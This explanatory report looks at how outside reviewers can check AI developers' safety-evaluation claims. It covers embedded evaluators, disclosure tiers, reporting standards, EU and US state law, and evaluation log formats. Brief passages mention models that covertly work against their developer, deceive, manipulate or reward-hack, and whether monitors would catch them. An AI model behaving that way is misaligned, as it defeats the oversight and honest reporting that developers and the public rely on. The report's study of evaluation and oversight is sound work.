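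The promises included freedom to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". According to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on October 5. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

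Anthropic then went further than those talks had suggested. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Infobae reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

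METR was the only evaluator at that level. Anthropic had earlier named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. An open letter from evaluators argues against this kind of commercial tie.

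OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether trained models behave as intended.

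Transluce's task is the closest to rechecking an evaluation claim. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. These tests measure behavior rather than capability, so the review wouldn't check a claim that a model can't attack networks.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will receive material including code, datasets, training runs with reasoning text and rewards, and query access to intermediate checkpoints. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but not because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI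 can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential.

Critics think this falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. Chat logs matter for evaluation claims because they could contain discussion of tests that a company ran and dropped, which wouldn't appear in a score table. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors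 can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of partners and for acting voluntarily, but agrees that this doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair. By late November 2026, the clearest case of employee-like access was METR's at Anthropic, and OpenAI had begun narrower pilots.

### Why developers withhold records

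Developers have four main reasons for not publishing the records behind a claim, and each covers less than they tend to withhold.

Some records are dangerous to release. A transcript of a successful attack shows readers how to repeat it, and a test of biological knowledge may name the pathogen of concern. Specialists also worry about attention hazards, where a report draws malicious people to an idea they hadn't considered. These are strong reasons to keep such records from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep them from a government biologist who already works with more dangerous material.

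Test questions lose their value if they end up in training data. This is a reason to hide tasks and solutions, but not scores, settings or the number of staff hours spent on elicitation.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so developers have good reason to guard their architectures, training methods and sampling methods. But the sampling method affects the score, and even an exact version name could reveal details of a model's architecture. One person told Reuters that what companies call intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

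Of the kinds of sensitive material, personal data matters least in evaluation records. Training sets may contain users' private material, and data protection law such as the EU's may prevent a company from sharing it. But an evaluation run on invented tasks in a sealed environment contains little personal data. Studies with human participants and tests that use real customer conversations contain more, though a developer can usually remove names before a reviewer sees the records.

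### Disclosure tiers

Records kept secret for different reasons should have different sharing rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes such rules for biology. The Forum is an industry body, and the tiers reflect its member companies' preliminary thinking.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations |
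| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and results, scaffolds and fine-tuning used for elicitation |
| 3 | The developer and others who must act on it | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

Elicitation methods are in the second tier only because the experts couldn't agree to make them public, though the Forum suggests that developers might publish the number of hours spent. The scheme doesn't assign transcripts or item-level scores to any tier, so a developer could follow it fully and still leave a reviewer unable to regrade anything.

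Many of the tiers depend on the evaluation's result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want more openness in every category when the claim is that a model lacks an ability. Their reasoning is sound, because a developer that says its model can't help build a weapon takes much less risk by showing how it checked.

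Bucknall and colleagues ask how to keep information private and the Forum asks who should see it, while Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that claims in NeurIPS papers carry less weight when their evidence is hidden. A claim whose evidence is public (Tier 1) counts as ordinary empirical support. If publishing the evidence would create a material risk, the researchers give it to a confidential panel or an approved auditor (Tier 2), and the claim counts as strong but qualified. If they can't do that either (Tier 3), the claim may appear only as context and can't support statements such as "below threshold".

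In the invented case, the developer could publish its score table with numbered tasks and let a panel read the tasks and transcripts. It could then keep its claim and note that the panel had reviewed the evidence in confidence. If it refused to show the transcripts to anyone, it could still report the 15% figure, but it could not use that figure to conclude that the model was safe to release.

Developers would be tempted to choose whichever tier suited them. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore let reviewers challenge the choice, and a paper that asks for confidential review without a good-faith reason faces rejection. The scheme applies only to papers submitted to the conference, but developers make most of their claims in model reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the credibility of peer review. That is true of the companies' research, but the scheme still doesn't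 cover their model reports. Readers of those reports can still apply the same principle by discounting claims that nobody outside the company has checked.

### Secure review

Reviewers need a place to read confidential material. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use routinely: on-site reading rooms, escorts, staff screening, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file a visitor opens. A reading room suits regrading well, since the reviewer needs to read transcripts but not take them away.

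The time needed is manageable if the reviewer picks the sample. Reading the 59 random transcripts needed to catch a fault that occurs in 5% of runs would take about 39 hours, or one working week. The reviewer also needs a computer in the room that can run the grading code, and permission to take notes and counts out of it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would spread the work among national AI institutes, university laboratories and independent evaluators such as METR, and choose the host by subject. Panels of five to seven people would review the most dangerous material under confidentiality agreements. The scheme would start with at most five papers a year, which suggests that capacity is small.

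### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators, like developers, have information they want to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues define the resulting problem with sets. P₁ is what the developer wants to hide, and R₂ is what the evaluator needs from the developer. P₂ is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R₁ is what the developer needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P₁ overlaps with R₂ or P₂ overlaps with R₁, and the problem is mutual if both pairs overlap.

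Suppose an outside evaluator writes 40 new hacking tasks to check the invented claim. The evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer wants to keep from outsiders. To prevent misuse, the developer asks to monitor the queries. But the queries contain the tasks, so the developer could train its next model on them.

Hiding the test method matters as well as hiding the questions. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and switched the pollution controls accordingly. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, because it runs the servers and usually knows when testing is happening.

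Most outside testing goes through the developer's own interface, so evaluators have to trust the developer not to log their queries. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark weren't willing to do that with their fully private questions, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set. OpenAI's promise not to retain queries helps, but an evaluator can't easily verify it.

SecureBio doesn't rely on trust alone to protect its tests. It never shares some of its tasks, and it compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It plants canary strings, unique pieces of text that can later show whether a test has leaked. It gives developers no solutions and reports only summary statistics, so they can't train on the particular tasks a model failed.

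That last precaution conflicts with the case for item-level data. A developer can protect its own tests by replacing task names with numbers when it publishes scores, but this may not protect an outside evaluator's tests. A developer that logged the evaluator's queries might match them to the numbered results by counting runs or comparing times. The evaluator could instead give the full table to a third party, but readers would then have to trust that party.

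Bucknall and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the whole test, in which a neutral intermediary sees both sides' material. The attested hardware and cryptographic proofs described earlier could do part of this job without an intermediary. But many existing proposals for private audits protect only the developer, and one requires the developer to read and approve all of the evaluator's code.

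Some people want developers to see everything in an evaluation, because developers know their models best. After METR, then part of ARC, tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped more if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that privacy limits how much developers can help, but think developers could give most of the same help by sharing more about the model, which would leave the evaluator independent.

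### The objection from secrecy

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that evidence can be scrutinized without being published. They are responding to the common objection that the most important tests can never be checked, because publishing the evidence for a claim about weapons would itself be dangerous. Medical ethics boards review patients' data without releasing it, scientists with security clearances review classified research, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone announces them. A developer should claim less unless qualified outsiders can see the evidence.

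This is a good answer for dangerous content, because governments already employ people who are allowed to see it, but a less complete one for trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed barring embedded staff from working at a rival at the same time, which would shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

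Rules to prevent capture by developers shrink the pool of eligible reviewers further. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit panels to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI institutes, and exclude anyone who had collaborated with the developer in the previous five years. A strict reading of the five-year rule could exclude institute staff who have tested the developer's models, and these staff may be best able to spot a weak evaluation.

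Confidential review also requires the public to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. When a panel says the evidence was adequate, the public can't see the evidence for that claim either. Reviewers may also soften their criticism to keep companies willing to invite outsiders, a pressure METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report. Outsiders can judge a panel's statement better if the reviewers list the records they saw, the ones they asked for and didn't get, and any redactions they disagreed with. METR's terms with Anthropic allow it to object publicly to redactions, and Apollo's terms with OpenAI allow it to describe the limits of its access.

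## What developers report and what the law requires

Most people have to judge an evaluation claim from the model report, because few will ever review the evidence on a confidential panel or inside a developer's office. Voluntary standards describe what a good report contains, and laws in the European Union, New York and California set a minimum. None of these laws requires a developer to publish its score tables or transcripts, but they differ in what it must keep and what officials can ask to see.

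### A checklist for model reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison with people or another baseline, and interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth a whole point.

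Only information in the model report counts. If a developer uses a published benchmark whose original paper gives scores for human experts, the developer must repeat those scores in its report or lose the credit. This is sensible because readers shouldn't have to assemble the evidence for a safety claim from several documents.

These are the criteria that bear most directly on raw evidence:

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit | What a reviewer still lacks |
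|---|---|---|---|
| Example task | One test item with a sample answer, with dangerous parts removed | Whether the example is typical in difficulty and relevance | The other items and answers |
| Size of the test | Number of items the model attempted | For a shortened test, the original length and how the testers chose the items | Which items the model solved |
| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it, with their qualifications | Whether anyone checked it, and how | The key itself |
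| Automated grader | Which model graded, its instructions in brief, and whether anyone validated it | Changes to the model, an example prompt, the number of grades per answer, and agreement with human graders | The answers and their grades |
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether one matches the released model | If not, an estimate of the difference in ability | A way to confirm the match |
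| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, and how far refusals affected the result | The refusals |
| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling method, tools and scaffold in brief | Example prompts where possible, token or time limits, temperature, and any fine-tuning data | The score after each change |
| Scores | A summary figure, such as the mean, with a measure of uncertainty | The number of runs, and the reason for choosing that figure | The score of each run |
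| Other test conditions | Results with different tools or safeguards, or a statement that the developer tried none | Summary figures for each condition | The runs behind them |

A report with full marks under the standard would tell readers far more than they usually learn, but they still couldn't recompute the result. The only raw material it must include is one example item with an answer. McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to plot the distribution of scores over all runs but don't require it, and they acknowledge that outsiders may not be able to replicate the results even from a very detailed report.

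STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but its designers think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple. If it were extended, the developer in the invented network-attack test would report 40 tasks, ten runs of each, a 15% success rate and an interval. The developer could choose the narrow interval that treats the runs as independent, even if the same six tasks produced every success. STREAM leaves the choice of uncertainty measure to the evaluator and only encourages an explanation when the choice is unusual. None of the 28 criteria covers how many runs the developer started and then discarded.

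STREAM is stricter about thresholds. A developer must state whether a score could count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability being tested. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges and say whether it set them before or after the test. A separate criterion is that the developer report which results would have changed its overall conclusion. A reader could then at least tell whether the developer chose the 25% threshold before it saw the 15% result.

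The criterion on other test conditions is the most likely to expose weak elicitation. In the standard's made-up example of good reporting, a model scores 47.3% in the ordinary set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when the testers also allow more resources and keep the best of five attempts. A report with only the first figure would be accurate but would understate what a patient attacker could get.

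McCaslin and colleagues kept the requirements light because they didn't want to add much work for a company's safety team or push anyone to publish dangerous details. A developer that withholds sensitive details can still earn the credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. A table of scores with numbered tasks would satisfy both concerns and would be easy to add to the next version.

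### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before the STREAM standard existed.

For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately and recorded the passages that supported each judgment. They settled disagreements with the third researcher, by majority vote if necessary. Only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers also sent their judgments to the companies and considered the replies. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they concede that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

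The reports varied a lot, even between tests in the same report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. These counts treat partial and full credit alike, so they make the reports look somewhat better than STREAM's point scores would.

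Reed and colleagues took the best example of each practice from any of the reports and found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met, of which eight were fully met. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement Reed and colleagues want just by copying one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some form of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without labeled intervals.

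No report met the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reviewers need example questions to judge whether a test measured the right thing, and elicitation details to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers also found elicitation poorly documented, so the gap isn't limited to biology.

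Three cases show how an omission can change what a reader concludes.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the scores were high enough to be worrying. When the researchers added experts' scores from other papers, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

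OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct option. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement. Regrading the original answers couldn't have revealed the difference, because the models had chosen only one option per question, so someone had to run the harder version. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it, and OpenAI did clearly explain a similar change to another test.

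Anthropic reported testing Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but gave no example. A reader can't tell whether the questions test recall of facts, which a search engine might supply, or planning, which would matter more. Publishing one of the 33 with the pathogen's name removed would answer that and do little to spoil the test.

Reed and colleagues suspect that developers withhold details of elicitation because they might help attackers or competitors, and suggest giving those details to an outside body that can vouch for the work. They understand why companies don't want rigid rules for interpreting results, since the science is young and staff have to weigh several kinds of evidence. They would settle for companies publishing in advance a list of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk, which they could later revise. This seems a fair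 compromise, because developers would keep their discretion but have to explain any departure from the list.

The comparison covers only three reports, from companies that were already among the most open, and its findings are well over a year old. The researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. They recommend repeating the comparison with newer models, which would show whether STREAM has changed anything.

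The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more firms but has less information about tests. It also grades companies on matters such as training data and computing power, so a developer could raise its score without releasing anything that helps a reviewer recheck a safety evaluation.

### Advice from government testers

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, comes from AAIMES Network, the international network of government testing bodies that also produced the best-practice document on automated tests mentioned earlier. It recommends disclosing at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It also recommends that evaluators who used a language model for grading give its version and prompt and explain how far people checked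 its grades.

The network also advises withholding dangerous test content, successful attack methods, and enough of the test set to keep it out of training data. Holding back a small portion does little good, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to withhold most of the set. For hidden data, evaluators should at least describe how they built and validated it, and perhaps add invented examples.

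The network says almost every evaluation should come with a confidence interval. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better. A safety claim needs this kind of interval because it allows for questions the testers didn't ask.

The network differs from STREAM on how strict a standard should be. It welcomes templates but worries that very rigid ones would encourage gaming or hold back new methods. McCaslin and colleagues also tried to prevent superficial compliance, but they did so by asking narrower questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. The narrow approach works better for raw records because it is easy to check whether a developer supplied 400 scores, while a developer can write an impressive paragraph about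 its methodology without doing much. The network's advice doesn't mention transcripts or scores for each task.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. The European Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, and companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

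The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), contains the rules on evaluations. It covers only the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Under the chapter, the developer sends a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This report is separate from the public system card.

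Measure 7.3 requires the developer to give its evaluation results in that report and explain how it ran the tests, scored them and elicited the model's abilities. The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

This is the only rule in this section that requires a developer to hand over actual test outputs without being asked. Five samples are too few to catch most faults. In the invented test, there would be a 44% chance that none of the five showed a successful attack, so the right to ask for more matters more than the minimum. Random selection also matters, because it bars the developer from picking flattering examples. The AI Office could enforce it by choosing the run numbers itself from a complete list, if the developer had kept one.

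The code also requires documentation. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, notes that Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter covers the additional documents that the Act requires for models with systemic risk. Under Annex XI of the Act, these include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results. Developers must keep the general documentation in the transparency chapter for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But because a detailed description of a test isn't its log, a developer could keep the description for ten years and delete the 400 transcripts after a month, unless the AI Office had already asked for them.

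### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that a developer has to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Its staff could use requested scores to recompute a result, or requested transcripts and grading code to regrade it.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, if the information it received isn't enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. With that access it could rerun a test or repeat the elicitation with more effort. A developer that refuses a request for information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

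On paper, the Commission's powers to request information and access go well beyond the voluntary arrangements between developers and outside testers, since a company can't decline because it dislikes the terms. The duties on developers took effect on August 2, 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start using these powers. Even then, it can obtain only records that still exist, and testing the current model may not show how the checkpoint behind last year's claim behaved. The powers would be more useful if developers had to keep the tested checkpoint and the logs for a fixed period.

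### New York's vanished duty

New York briefly adopted such a rule for test records in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the governor signed on December 19, 2025. The act applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train the largest models (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Before releasing one of these models, a company had to record the tests and results behind its safety assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure." It had to keep that record for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

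The rule would have required developers to keep most of what is needed to rerun an evaluation, but it didn't clearly cover the transcripts needed for regrading. It also applied only "as and when reasonably possible".

The act didn't say how a third party would get the records, either. State officials could demand to see the company's safety protocol, but the act gave them no such right to the test records, though a lawsuit might have forced the company to produce them. An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, would have required a yearly independent audit by someone with access to unredacted material. Legislators removed the audit before the bill reached the governor.

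On March 27, 2026, the governor signed an amendment that she had negotiated with legislators. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the whole article. The new article has no equivalent of the earlier duty to keep records that others could use to replicate the tests. The current version, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

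The new article requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can do this in a system card. If a company removes passages from a published document, it must explain why and keep the original text for five years. The retention requirement covers only text removed from the document, so it doesn't apply to transcripts that were never included.

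The invented developer could comply by publishing a page with the 15%, the 25% threshold and the names of any outside testers, even if it deleted the logs the next day.

The legislature kept a rule against false statements but dropped its mention of omissions. The December text forbade companies to knowingly make misleading statements "or omissions" in or about the documents the law required. The March text forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer ran its test five times and reported only the lowest score, the attorney general might still argue that the report was misleading, but would need the other four results to prove it, and the law no longer requires the developer to keep them.

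The amendment also cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the December amounts. For the smallest company the new rules cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Some of this could change without another vote. The amendment creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law, and the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could ask for score tables or sample transcripts. Companies must also describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, so if a standard for evaluation records became widely accepted, the office could ask companies how they apply it.

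### California

The amendment brought New York's law close to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two laws set identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, and use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. California's law therefore also requires summaries of assessments, but not the records behind them. It caps fines at $1 million per violation.

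California's law, unlike New York's, protects employees who report problems. This could matter for evaluation claims because staff know about tests that a company ran but left out of its report. If the company has no duty to keep the records, staff testimony may be the only evidence of those tests.

New York's December text stays in the table below as a comparison, since the amendment replaced it.

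| Regime | Records the developer must keep | What an authority sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for signatories with the most advanced models | Detailed description of evaluations and results | Results, methods and elicitation, with at least five random samples per relevant evaluation and more on request | A summary of the Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
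| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | No further records | Documents and other information on request, and access to the model for an evaluation | Nothing |
| New York, December 2025 text | Tests and results in enough detail to replicate the procedure, for the time in use plus five years | The safety protocol on request, and incident reports | The safety protocol, with redactions |
| New York, March 2026 text | Original wording of redacted passages, for five years | A summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule, and incident reports | The safety framework and summaries of risk assessments and their results, with redactions |
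| California, SB 53 | Original wording of redacted passages, for five years | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The same framework and summaries as in New York |

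## File formats for evaluation records

How long a reviewer needs to make sense of 400 transcripts depends largely on the file format. A schema specifies the fields in a record, the type of value each field takes and which fields are required. For example, a schema for test results might require a model name as text and a score as a number from 0 to 1. A program can then check thousands of records for missing or malformed entries, and a script written for one developer's records will work on another's if both use the same schema.

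Agent programs mostly don't share a log schema. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compares the logs of two coding agents, OpenHands, which records its actions as a flat list, and Moatless, which records them as a layered tree. A script that counts file edits in one would find none in the other, so the study first converts both to its own layout. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reduces every log to an ordered list of entries, each with a role (such as user or tool) and its text. That works for nearly any agent, but it turns structured tool calls into plain text. A reviewer looking for every command that timed out would have to guess how each agent words a time-out.

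Large comparisons of evaluation results can take weeks of data preparation before any research begins, according to Batzner and colleagues. Converting records between formats also adds a source of error, because a mistake in a reviewer's converter can look like a mistake in the evaluation.

### What an Inspect log holds

Inspect, UK AISI's publicly available evaluation software, writes one log file each time somebody runs a test, so the invented network-attack test would produce a single file with all 400 runs. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes two file types, plain text and a compressed format that is typically an eighth of the size. *inspect log*, also from UK AISI, documents a command that prints either as text. The fields below come from UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference for the format.

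| Part of the file | Contents | Recheck it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Test name and version, model name, generation settings, limits, versions of software packages, code commit | Rerun |
| Plan | The steps of the scaffold and their parameters | Rerun, and a starting point for re-elicitation |
| Runs | Input, correct answer, messages, events, output, scores, token counts, times, errors, and any limit that ended the run | Regrade |
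| Results | Average scores, with the number of runs scored and unscored | Recompute |
| Changes | Edited scores, invalidated runs, and settings that somebody altered during the test | Finding out what changed, when and why |

This is a shortened record of an invented run, the seventh attempt at task 22. It uses Inspect's field names and leaves out the messages and events, which would take up most of the space.

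```json
{
  "id": "task-22",
  "epoch": 7,
  "input": "Find the flag on the file server.",
  "target": "the correct flag",
  "sandbox": {"type": "docker", "config": "compose.yaml"},
  "scores": {"flag_check": {"value": 0, "history": []}},
  "turn_count": 212,
  "token_limit": 2500000,
  "token_limit_usage": 2503118,
  "limit": {"type": "token", "limit": 2500000},
  "error": null,
  "invalidation": null
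}
```

The run failed because the model used up its tokens. Nothing crashed, and nobody changed the score or removed the run from the results. A table of scores would show only a zero, so a reader would need the messages to tell whether the model was close to a solution or had spent 212 turns without making progress.

It is easy to recompute the 15% from such a file. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn logs into tables with one row per run, message or event, and a reviewer can average the scores in a spreadsheet. Inspect can also redo its own statistics, but if the developer wrote a custom formula, Inspect has to run the developer's code. The reference advises doing this only with logs you trust. Reviewers have the log because nobody outside has checked it yet, so it makes sense for them to run the code on an isolated machine.

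The flag in task 22 is easy to regrade because the file contains both the correct answer and the model's messages. For a grader that runs unit tests, however, the log may lack the agent's final patch.

To help others rerun the evaluation, the log records the exact code commit and whether the testers had uncommitted changes. If they did, the commit isn't quite the code they ran. The log also gives the model's name, but the name doesn't identify the checkpoint.

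Testers can change some limits while a test is running. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a snapshot of a harness isn't enough when the harness changes during a test, and proposes a standard record of material changes. The paper found no rule that specifically requires the kind of harness record it proposes. Inspect already logs changes that testers make through its control commands, including who made each change, when, and the old and new values.

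By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and reply for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that fail, which limits what a reviewer can check. Testers can set it to keep them all, but they can also turn off the detailed logging of runs. Saving storage isn't a strong reason to turn it off. At about four characters per token, 400 runs of 2.5 million tokens come to about 4 gigabytes of text, and removing repeated messages and compressing the file has shrunk typical agent logs about tenfold.

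Inspect's editing functions record who changed a score and why, but anyone with write access can edit a log without using them, so the edit history may be incomplete. A published hash of the original file would let readers detect such changes.

### A format for agent transcripts

The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) covers only the transcript. The Go Authors, who maintain the Go programming language, describe it as a response to competing log formats. Each file has a version number, a description of the agent and an ordered list of steps. A step may contain a message, the agent's tool calls, their results and the number of tokens used. Harbor is a framework for running agents in containers. Its documentation, *Trajectory format*, explains how it converts OpenHands logs to ATIF by turning each event into a step and splitting running totals into an amount per step.

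ATIF can also record runs in which an agent delegates work. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) notes that transcripts branch when an agent starts subagents, and one run becomes a tree of sessions. NVIDIA's *Module atif* lists a record type that links to a subagent's transcript. *atif*, an unofficial Python package on PyPI, supports subagent transcripts inside the main file.

ATIF's metrics cover token use and cost but not whether the run succeeded, so a reviewer who wants to regrade it needs the task, the correct answer and the original grade from another source. Tools also use different versions of ATIF. Harbor's example uses 1.4, the trajectory described in NVIDIA's *Struct Atif Trajectory* uses 1.7 and the Python package uses 1.8. ATIF is not the only candidate. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that some companies have begun to use conventions for agent logs from OpenTelemetry,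 a general standard for monitoring software.

### Every Eval Ever, field by field

Inspect logs and ATIF files record what happened during a test. Every Eval Ever is a format for published results from any software. Batzner and colleagues developed it with feedback from about 150 researchers and described it in June 2026. Each record has four main blocks and an optional companion file. The right-hand column shows what the invented developer might enter.

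| Block | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a document | The developer, first party, own run |
| Model and access route | Developer and model name, and either the remote service or the local software that ran the model | Local software, with its version number |
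| Generation settings | Temperature, token limit, number of samples, stop sequences, and further details such as tools and sandbox configuration | Temperature 1.0, 2.5 million tokens per run |
| Results | Name, type and range of each metric, whether lower is better, the score and its uncertainty | Success rate from 0 to 1, score 0.15, standard error 0.018 |
| Run-level file (optional) | Input, correct answer, output or messages, score, token use and errors for each run | 400 rows |

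The source block lets readers distinguish a developer's score for its own model from an outsider's. The label isn't always clear, because a website may collect a score that somebody else measured. In July 2026, contributors were still discussing how to define the label.

The results block prevents confusion over what a number means. Perplexity, for example, measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and is calculated as e^(total loss ÷ number of units). Some programs count tokens as the units and others count words, so the same total loss on the same text gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word. Recording the unit keeps readers from mistaking these for different results.

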